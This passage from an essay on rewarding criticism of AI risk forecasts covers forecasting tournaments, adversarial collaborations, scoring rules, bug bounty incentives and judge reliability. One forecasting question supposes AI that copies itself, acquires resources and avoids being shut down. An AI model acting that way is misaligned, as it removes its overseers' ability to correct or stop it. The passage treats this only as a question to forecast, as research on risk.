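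The project also invited sceptics to bet, so they could be paid without persuading the team. Diego Basch will win $100 if AI has not reached the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, and pay $100 if it has. They agreed that an outsider, Guillermo Rauch, would decide. Jan Kulveit offered odds of eight to one that *AI 2027* will prove less accurate than a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, and a group of judges will settle that bet in 2028. The stakes are small, and the results will come too late to inform decisions made before then.

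## Forecasting studies in which people were paid to argue about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran two studies that recorded people's estimates of AI risk before and after they argued about it. The judges of the AI Worldviews Contest, by contrast, never published what they believed after reading the entries. Neither study brought the people worried about AI and the sceptics much closer together. In the more intensive study, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Half of the worried participants who lowered their estimates gave news about AI policy as the reason.

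### The persuasion tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to a post by Bridget Williams and the institute, it had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, partly in teams.

The institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that helped others forecast more accurately. Without the second reward, participants competing on accuracy would do better to keep good arguments to themselves.

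The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts were more pessimistic about every cause of extinction in the tournament, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

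Critics suggested several reasons for this. One participant reported that team discussion had declined over the months. Another complained that few of the experts seemed to know much about machine learning. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had to learn them while working on a dozen other questions. The institute designed its next study partly to test these explanations.

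### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and was funded by Open Philanthropy. A version appeared in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

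The institute picked 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The institute also recruited 11 people it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%, starting with recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population tiny or very poor for at least a million years.

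The institute paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that divided them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Group | Median risk by 2100, at the start | At the end | Range at the end |
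|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, and the group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to respond. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like the result of an argument: a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Comparing only the medians would therefore have overstated the debate's effect.

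Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the institute asked participants for the other side's best arguments, their answers closely matched what the other side had written. The sceptics had also read a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous, and had questioned experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The worried group seems to have had no equivalent introduction to the sceptics' case, so the study better tests whether the worried side's arguments persuade sceptics than whether the sceptics' arguments persuade the worried side.

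Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't reliably change minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and most of the rest said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, but nobody can run one to test whether a catastrophe will happen in 2090.

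### The questions that would change their minds

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 candidate "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change people's estimates of the risk. Participants then spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of these, and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. For each question, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how high they would put the long-term risk if it was. The organisers calculated the risk estimate that a no would imply. The table gives group medians.

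| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Worried group: chance of yes | Worried group: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down? | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Will three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates? | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
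| Will the tournament's median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more? | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Will two major powers be officially at war for at least a year? | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |

The first question did most to bring the two sides together and was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant, but its effect was small. A sceptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake put the risk at 0.2%, and a worried participant called Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers found the dangerous abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. Combining their forecasts gives a 22% chance that testers would find the abilities. Weighting the two possible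 gaps by that chance, the organisers put the expected gap at about 21.5 points, roughly 1.2 less than before.

Most of that expected agreement comes from the possibility that nothing alarming happens and Yael becomes a little less worried. A positive finding would make the median sceptic ten times as worried, but the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely.

Each group expected to learn most from a change of mind among people like its own members. It would make no difference to the median sceptic if the safety researchers became much less worried. The two sides therefore disagree about whose judgement counts as evidence. This isn't necessarily tribalism, because people can reasonably expect to be convinced by whatever convinces those they trust.

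People may also be bad at predicting how they would react. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said that the disasters would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour on a nearly identical question, the median answer was 17%, lower than if the disasters didn't happen, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Presumably some participants had decided that a disaster would frighten governments into acting.

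A major advance in AI wouldn't necessarily bring the two sides closer together. One of the quick questions was whether AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The worried group gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. By their own forecasts, if it happened, the median estimate of the risk would be 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics, the same as at the end of the study.

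### More agreement about the distant future

The two groups disagreed much less about whether AI would eventually go badly. The institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the human population and a collapse in people's wellbeing. The worried group gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen in the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The worried group expected most of the danger to come before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the following centuries. The median date at which participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

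Both groups also thought that by 2100 AI would probably outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group gave it 88%. If only such AI could cause an existential catastrophe, dividing each group's final median for catastrophe by these figures gives the chance that the AI would cause one if it were built. That chance is about 23% for the worried group (20 ÷ 88) and 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12 ÷ 90). The calculation is rough because the medians come from different people, but nearly all of the disagreement is about what such AI would do, rather than whether anyone will build it.

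The sceptics doubted that an AI would have a reason to kill everyone, thought doing so would be very hard, and expected people to respond to warning signs. They also distrusted long theoretical arguments about unprecedented events. The worried group thought that many different goals would lead an AI to compete with humans for resources, and that past rates of change were a poor guide to a technology this unusual. The two groups also disagreed about which claim needed strong evidence. For the sceptics, it was that humanity would die out after surviving for so long, and for the worried group, it was that humanity could survive alongside something more intelligent.

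### Scoring the short-term forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
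|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

This is good evidence that the experts had a better sense of how fast AI was improving, though four questions about the same trend provide much weaker evidence than four independent ones would. Someone who underestimated language models in general would probably have got all four wrong.

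Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, but experts did so by more. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, which made the AI experts more accurate and the climate experts less so.

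The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

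The institute also checked whether the people who were most accurate about the near future viewed long-term risks differently from the rest. The correlations were all close to zero, so the accuracy scores give almost no reason to favour either the worried people's estimates or the sceptics'.

The superforecasters' mistakes about AI should make them expect powerful AI sooner, but that alone would hardly affect their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. If the sceptics in the later study became certain of very capable AI by 2100 and changed no other views, their estimate would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%. They might well change other views, though, because several of them assumed that society would have time to notice and fix problems, and faster progress is a reason to doubt that. Nobody can tell from benchmark scores how much their estimates should change as a result.

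More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Even the outcome in 2100 may do little to show which forecasters were right. If no catastrophe has happened, someone who gave it a 20% chance will have given the actual outcome 80%, and someone who gave it 0.12% will have given the actual outcome 99.88%. That would favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.25, less than many ordinary forecasting questions would.

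### Paying for a forecast before the answer is known

For a question that will soon have an answer, a sponsor can make honesty the best policy by using a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they really believe. One common version charges a forecaster who reports probability p a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 20% expects this penalty:

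0.2 × (1 − p)² + 0.8 × p²

Reporting 20% gives an expected penalty of 0.16. Reporting 10% or 30% gives 0.17, so shading the answer in either direction costs money.

A sponsor can't use this rule for extinction by 2100, because forecasters would have to wait decades for their money, and nobody would be alive to collect it if extinction happened. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring instead. Skilled forecasters earn money by predicting one another's forecasts, so the sponsor can pay them as soon as everyone has answered. The tournament used this method to reward forecasts of long-term risks.

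The method relies on each team expecting the others to aim for accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this makes the most accurate answer the natural one for them all to settle on. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) provides some experimental support. The study randomly assigned some forecasters to predict other people's forecasts and others to predict real outcomes under a proper scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group.

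But the method can reward agreement on a wrong answer. Suppose that everyone in two groups privately puts a risk at 10% but expects the others to say 2%, perhaps because a well-known report gave that figure. If the penalty is the squared distance from the other group's median, and that median is 2%, a forecaster who says 10% is penalized 0.08², or 0.0064, and one who says 2% is not penalized. So everyone can collect the full reward by giving the sponsor a figure that none of them believes.

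The experiment doesn't rule this out for AI risk, because the researchers could check the answers to its questions. People who forecast elections or prices have often seen similar questions resolved, so they have some idea of what an accurate forecast looks like. Nobody has that experience with human extinction, and forecasters would not be penalized for a mistake that both groups share. The best answer also depends on which group they are paid to predict. For extinction from AI, it would have been 0.38% for the tournament's superforecasters and 3% for its AI experts.

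In the tournament, the people who did best at predicting others' forecasts also gave the lowest estimates of AI risk. This may only show that people find it easier to predict views they share, since superforecasters made up more than half of the participants, though some readers took it as a reason to trust low estimates. Questions with real answers provide better evidence, and on those, accuracy had no clear connection with views on risk.

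### How far the results apply to contests

The 22 people in the adversarial collaboration can't represent everyone with a view on AI risk. The institute chose them because they disagreed strongly, and people with more moderate or less settled opinions might have changed their views more. The worried group was also recruited largely through the study's funder and its contacts, so its members may have had other things in common besides their concern about AI. The tournament was larger, but its participants had to divide their attention among many other subjects.

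A contest judge reads a finished essay that someone has spent weeks improving, and can't ask the author anything. The studies' participants talked live with people who could answer their objections, but who may not have been the best advocates for their side. The studies therefore don't rule out that an essay could change a grantmaker's mind, but they make it less surprising that Open Philanthropy's judges reported so little change after reading six good ones.

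Nobody in either study had to decide where to spend money. A grantmaker deciding whether to approve a grant might examine an inconvenient argument more carefully than a participant paid by the hour, or might resist it more because changing their mind would be embarrassing.

A funding decision might not depend on resolving this disagreement. One participant thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Those figures are close to the groups' median estimates for such a disaster, which were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the worried group. If a funder's threshold for acting were below 1%, it would make the same decision on either estimate. If the threshold were 5%, the decision would depend on which group was right, and two months of paid argument did not settle that.

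## Which features help when no test settles the question

Sceptics and people worried about AI risk were paid to argue for two months and barely moved closer to agreement, so a sponsor can't assume that its judges will recognise good criticism on that subject. Offering a bigger prize is a poor remedy, because careless entries can also win when judges are unreliable. The features most worth copying from other fields are a promised response by a fixed date and staff time to act on findings, since neither depends on proving who is right. Paying for criticism once it is proven works well in security, but it helps only with the parts of a forecast that someone can test.

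### Why a bigger prize can backfire

A critic who cares only about money should do the work if

p × a × prize > cost

Here p is the chance that the criticism is correct, and a is the chance that the judge accepts a correct one. Suppose checking a forecast takes $4,000 worth of a critic's time and has a 50% chance of finding a real mistake. If the judge accepts 95% of correct criticisms, as might happen when both sides can run the same code, the critic breaks even at a prize of about $8,400. If the judge accepts only 30%, the break-even prize is about $26,700.

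Now suppose the judge also accepts wrong criticisms 20% of the time. Someone could spend $500 on an entry that sounds convincing but is wrong. With a prize of $26,700, the entry would earn $5,340 on average, a profit of $4,840. The careful critic would sometimes win with a wrong criticism too, so their chance of payment would rise from 15% to 25%, but their average profit would be only about $2,700. The prize would have to exceed $70,000 before careful work paid better than careless work.

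Whether careful work pays better depends on the gap between the rates at which a judge accepts right and wrong criticisms. The gap is 10 percentage points for the judge who accepts 30% of right criticisms and 20% of wrong ones. If a judge accepts 95% and 2% instead, the gap is 93 points, and careful work pays better at any prize above about $7,500.

Even a perfect judge doesn't stop people from submitting invalid reports. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models a sponsor that never pays for an invalid report. Bounty hunters in the model still have no reason to check their reports before sending them, because checking takes time and there is no penalty for being wrong. HackerOne said that its share of invalid reports fell from 54% to about 25% after it let sponsors restrict people who sent too many reports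 or too many bad ones. Such rules also turn away some people with real findings.

Some platforms have since tried deposits. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) reports that the platform Cantina keeps a researcher's deposit if the report is spam, but returns it if the report was wrong but made in good faith. The refund matters a great deal when judging is poor. In the invented case, the judge rejects the careful critic 75% of the time and the careless one 80% of the time. If the sponsor kept the deposit after every rejection, a deposit of $3,600 would drive away the careful critic, but the careless one would stay until the deposit passed $6,050. Judges can probably tell more easily whether critics did the work than whether they are right.

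Oyama and colleagues also modelled when such entry costs help the sponsor. In their main example, higher entry costs reduced the number of expert researchers from about 26 to nine. If reports were free to process, the sponsor's total costs rose by 9%, because attackers exploited more unreported flaws. Entry costs helped only when processing reports was expensive enough, and that threshold was higher for sponsors with more to lose from an attack. A contest on AI risk has no attackers racing the critics, so the figures don't apply to it. But a funder that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one view has a lot to lose by missing a good criticism, so it should be willing to read many bad ones.

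### How unreliable judges are

The 30% and 20% are invented, and nobody has measured the real rates for arguments about AI risk. The nearest evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, which in 2021 sent some papers to two separate committees without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of 882 papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed least about which papers to pick for special presentation. One committee picked 29 and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

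Those lists covered about 3% of the papers. The AI Worldviews Contest gave prizes to about 4% of its entries, so if judging essays is equally noisy, a second panel would have chosen mostly different winners. The experiment measures disagreement rather than error, since two committees can agree on a paper that is wrong, or differ because they care about different things.

Judges can be inconsistent about bug reports too. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found 259 pairs of very similar reports on HackerOne that had received different verdicts. The reporter with the better reputation got the better verdict in 60% of the pairs and the worse one in 25%, and in the rest the two reporters had equal reputations. This is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks, because some of the pairs went to different companies, and a flaw that matters on one website may be harmless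 on another.

Zheng and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to judge reports from their text alone. It accepted 91% of the valid ones, but also 72% of the invalid ones, so under the model above, using it as a judge would make careless entries very profitable. For reports about leaked information, the share of invalid reports it accepted fell from 71% to 14% when it was shown similar past cases with the reasons for any rejections. Newer models may do better without such help. A sponsor of AI risk contests could also publish its past decisions and reasons, but it would have far fewer decisions to publish, and nobody would know which were correct.

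Noisy judging also affects who enters. Adda and Ottaviani (2024), in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, argue that weaker researchers stay away when reviewers judge accurately and apply when reviewers are erratic enough to give them a chance. At the European Research Council, fields where reviewing was one standard deviation noisier attracted 0.4 standard deviations more applications. The same incentive attracts careless critics, although this evidence comes from grant applicants.

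The case for using a large contest to find one brilliant argument is weaker when entries can't be scored objectively. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied 9,661 software contests and found that adding competitors made everyone try less hard. On problems with no established method, it still improved the best solution, because more people were trying different approaches. Arguments about AI risk have no established method either, but the software contests had objective scores, so the organisers could recognise the best solution. Without such scores, adding entries also gives a noisy judge more chances to overrate one of them, which is the optimizer's curse that Haber described to GiveWell.

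### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Economists and computer scientists have designed ways to pay for information that a sponsor can't verify. In these methods, known as peer prediction, each person's reward depends only on their own report and their peers' reports, as *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) explains. Reciprocal scoring, which the Forecasting Research Institute used for long-term risks, is one example.

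The simplest version would pay two judges whenever they agree, but then both could call every essay sound and collect the full amount. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) instead proposes paying for mutual information, a measure of how much one person's answers help to predict another's. Two judges who call all 100 essays sound would earn nothing, because their answers don't vary and so knowing one judge's answers doesn't help to predict the other's. If they independently pick out many of the same 20 essays as unsound, they would earn a good deal. The scheme also aims to keep people honest when they think they are in the minority.

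The method suits a large batch of similar items, such as medical images that several doctors label. An AI risk contest might have two judges score every essay this way, and the payment would give them a reason to read carefully. The sponsor would still not know whether the judges were right, because the method, like reciprocal scoring, can reward a shared mistake, such as marking down essays in an unfamiliar style. The method also offers little to a critic who has noticed something nobody else has, since there are no similar reports to compare it with.

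Peer prediction has practical problems even in easier settings. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) notes that people rarely use it, partly because the original method requires the sponsor to know participants' prior beliefs, and partly because some forms of collusion pay at least as well as honesty. In laboratory experiments, participants did not always tell the truth.

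### Assigned and sincere dissent

Sponsors can also either find people who disagree or assign someone to disagree. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether the choice affects the people who hear the criticism, and describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first experiment, participants sat behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They all favoured low compensation. One apparent member of the group argued for much more. In one version this person seemed to believe it, and in the other the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate to oppose the group's view. The researchers had scripted the messages, so the arguments were identical. Participants who faced apparently sincere dissent then listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons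 why they had been right.

The second experiment used a management problem to compare sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who was known to believe what they were arguing. Only sincere dissent led participants to suggest more solutions. Asking someone to play devil's advocate removed the benefit, even when that person believed the argument.

Neither experiment tested whether people reached a correct answer, so they show that sincere dissent broadens thinking, not that it improves decisions. Other studies complicate the picture:

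- *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers. Real disagreement within a group did more than a devil's advocate to stop its members from looking only for information that supported their preference.
- Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a failing choice when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.
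- Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, note that in earlier research devil's advocates improved decisions compared with relying on experts and having no conflict at all.

Assigned dissent therefore seems better than none, and sincere dissent better still. None of these studies paid critics for persuading anyone, so they don't show whether a prize makes a sincere critic sound like someone playing a role. GiveWell's red team was assigned to find fault, and its work still changed where money went, probably because people can check a figure for malaria deaths however strongly the critic feels about it. Sincerity should matter more when listeners can't check the claim.

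### Seven features from other programmes

**Payment on proof** carries over to code and arithmetic, where it brings the judge's error rates close to those of a good bug bounty, but not to the chance of catastrophe, because no critic can supply the proof. It may also draw critics towards small errors and away from doubtful assumptions, as bug bounties favour single flaws over their common causes. A strict demand for proof can also exclude real findings. Oyama and colleagues describe how the security company GitGuardian got nothing for reporting leaked private keys, because the reviewers wanted evidence that it could have obtained only by carrying out an attack.

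**Narrow scope** makes criticism easier to write and judge, and it lets a sponsor ask for criticism relevant to a particular decision. But it can also exclude the most important assumptions from criticism. Suppose a forecast depends on five inputs and on the belief that a past trend will continue. If critics correct all five inputs and each correction lowers the result by 5%, the result falls by 23% in total. But the forecast could be wrong by decades if the trend is about to break. A contest limited to the inputs won't reveal that error, yet the sponsor can cite the five accepted criticisms as evidence of openness. Narrow scope is still worth copying if the sponsor lists what it has excluded and sets aside separate money and different judges for criticism of that list.

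**An outside judge** has less to lose from admitting that the sponsor is wrong. But on AI risk, superforecasters and AI experts gave such different estimates that the choice of judge can determine the answer. Outsiders may also miss faults. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), 142 medical researchers each scored 15 randomly assigned grant proposals. They gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, apparently because they noticed more problems. They also marked down the most novel proposals, so a very unusual criticism might do badly with any panel. An outsider is most useful for easier questions, such as whether the sponsor answered the critic's actual argument. A sponsor could also give a tenth of the entries to a second panel, as NeurIPS did, and publish how often the two panels disagreed.

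**Severity scales** work for a forecast if the sponsor publishes a model that anyone can run, because it can then pay according to how far a correction moves the result. The AI Futures Project, for example, could measure the effect of the coding error that titotal found in months. For a disputed input, the same rule would reward critics for picking the most sensitive number and arguing for an extreme value. For a philosophical objection, a scale would mostly record the judge's opinion and make it look more precise than it is, much as the choice of labels affected scores in Twitter's contest. A flat fee is better for both disputed inputs and philosophical objections.

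**A promised response by a fixed date** should work well in contests on AI risk, because the sponsor can keep the promise without agreeing with the critic. It also attracts careful critics without adding any incentive for people who only want the money. If a serious answer is worth $1,500 to the careful critic in the invented case, and the judge accepts 30% of correct criticisms, the prize that critic needs to break even falls from about $26,700 to $16,700. A deadline might encourage staff to publish a quick defence and then feel bound by it. Sponsors should therefore also promise a second response, perhaps after six months, like the one in which the AI Futures Project corrected its first reply to titotal.

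**Staff time** mattered at GiveWell, where the red team's findings led to far more follow-up than the contest's, and at curl, where it is now the main constraint. One person could read each of Open Philanthropy's 135 entries for two hours in about seven working weeks, but investigating each for two days would take more than a year. A sponsor without enough staff time should invite fewer entries. But more time may only help staff write better rebuttals, and on questions of basic outlook it may achieve as little as it did in the forecasting studies. It is most useful for criticisms that staff can check by looking something up or running a test.

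**Career credit** is the hardest of the seven to assess. Maillart and colleagues note that some bug bounty programmes offer researchers reputation instead of money, but the bug hunters surveyed by Akgul and colleagues ranked reputation among the least important benefits. A citable, reviewed publication would probably help academics who can't justify weeks of work on a contest entry, but it would do much less for someone who hopes for a grant from the sponsor they are criticising. Judges should not see names, because there may have been favouritism on HackerOne, and critics should be able to stay anonymous afterwards.

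### Splitting up a forecast

These features are easier to combine if the sponsor treats a forecast as several claims. For example, a hypothetical foundation plans to spend $10 million on AI safety projects that will finish within two years. Its model gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2035. In January it publishes that figure and a commitment to move $4 million to a PhD programme if the figure falls below 35%. The programme's first graduates will be ready in 2033. Four critics then dispute different parts of the forecast.

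| What the critic disputes | How the foundation pays | What record would show an effect |
|---|---|---|
| A line of code that exaggerates how much AI speeds up research | A bounty of $2,000 once staff reproduce the error | Both versions of the code, with the forecast from each |
| An input: AI tools already make researchers 30% faster | A commissioned review, for $15,000 whatever the reviewers find | The old value, the review and the new value, all dated |
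| An extrapolation: AI will keep completing longer tasks at the same rate of improvement | A resolvable forecast, with payment for accuracy | Both sides' probabilities before the result, and the revised forecast after it |
| A prior belief: a model like this deserves to be taken at face value | A published exchange, with a fixed fee for each side | Each board member's figure before and after, and the minutes of the decision |

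The coding error is the simplest criticism. Staff run the corrected code, the forecast falls from 50% to 46%, and the critic gets paid. The plan stays the same because the forecast is still above 35%, so this criticism reaches the third of the five steps, a revised estimate.

To review the input, the foundation and the critic each choose a reviewer, and they agree beforehand which kinds of study count. The reviewers conclude that 10% is more realistic than 30%, which lowers the forecast to 40%. If the reviewers couldn't agree, the foundation could run the model with each value and see whether the choice affected the grant.

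The third critic expects progress to slow. The foundation gives the trend a 60% chance of continuing and a slowdown a 40% chance. It puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 50% if the trend continues and 25% if progress slows, which gives its current estimate of 40%. Both sides agree to test whether an AI system will complete at least half of a secret set of month-long programming tasks by the end of next year. They put the chance of this at 80% if the trend continues and 30% if progress is slowing.

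If the AI passes, the foundation should raise its confidence in the trend from 60% to 80%, and the forecast rises to 45%. If the AI fails, the foundation should lower its confidence to 30%, and the forecast falls to 32.5%. That is below the 35% threshold, so the foundation moves the $4 million. Anyone could check that the criticism had changed the decision, because the rule, the probabilities and the result would be public and dated.

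One such test is not much evidence, since a trend can last through next year and break the year after. Adding more tests may help less than it seems to, because they can depend on the same question. When the AI Futures Project invited sceptics to bet, most of the proposed bets depended on whether AI progress would suddenly accelerate in 2027 or 2028. The project keeps part of the record that the foundation would need. In one of its planned quarterly updates, it reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and listed the reasons. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. But unless a forecast like this is linked to a decision, nobody can tell what a change in it affects.

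The fourth critic thinks that models of unprecedented technologies usually predict them too early, and would halve any figure they produce. The foundation should first check whether halving the figure would change its decision under its own rule. Halving 40% gives 20%, which is below the rule's 35% threshold, so the grant depends on the disagreement. If the threshold were 15%, both figures would be above it, and the foundation would not need to settle the disagreement.

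Since it does matter, the foundation pays for two rounds of published argument. It chooses a critic who really holds this view, and each side restates the other's case until the other accepts the summary. Judging by the forecasting studies, the board members will probably change their figures very little. If they don't change the grant, the criticism will have reached only the second step, investigation. The public will at least know that $4 million depends on a judgement nobody can test, and why the board made that judgement.

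A foundation could still avoid an awkward finding by calling it a difference in prior beliefs. The critic should therefore choose how to classify the finding, and an outsider should settle any dispute about that choice. The outsider would only have to decide whether there is a test that both sides ought to accept, which is much easier than deciding when AGI will arrive.
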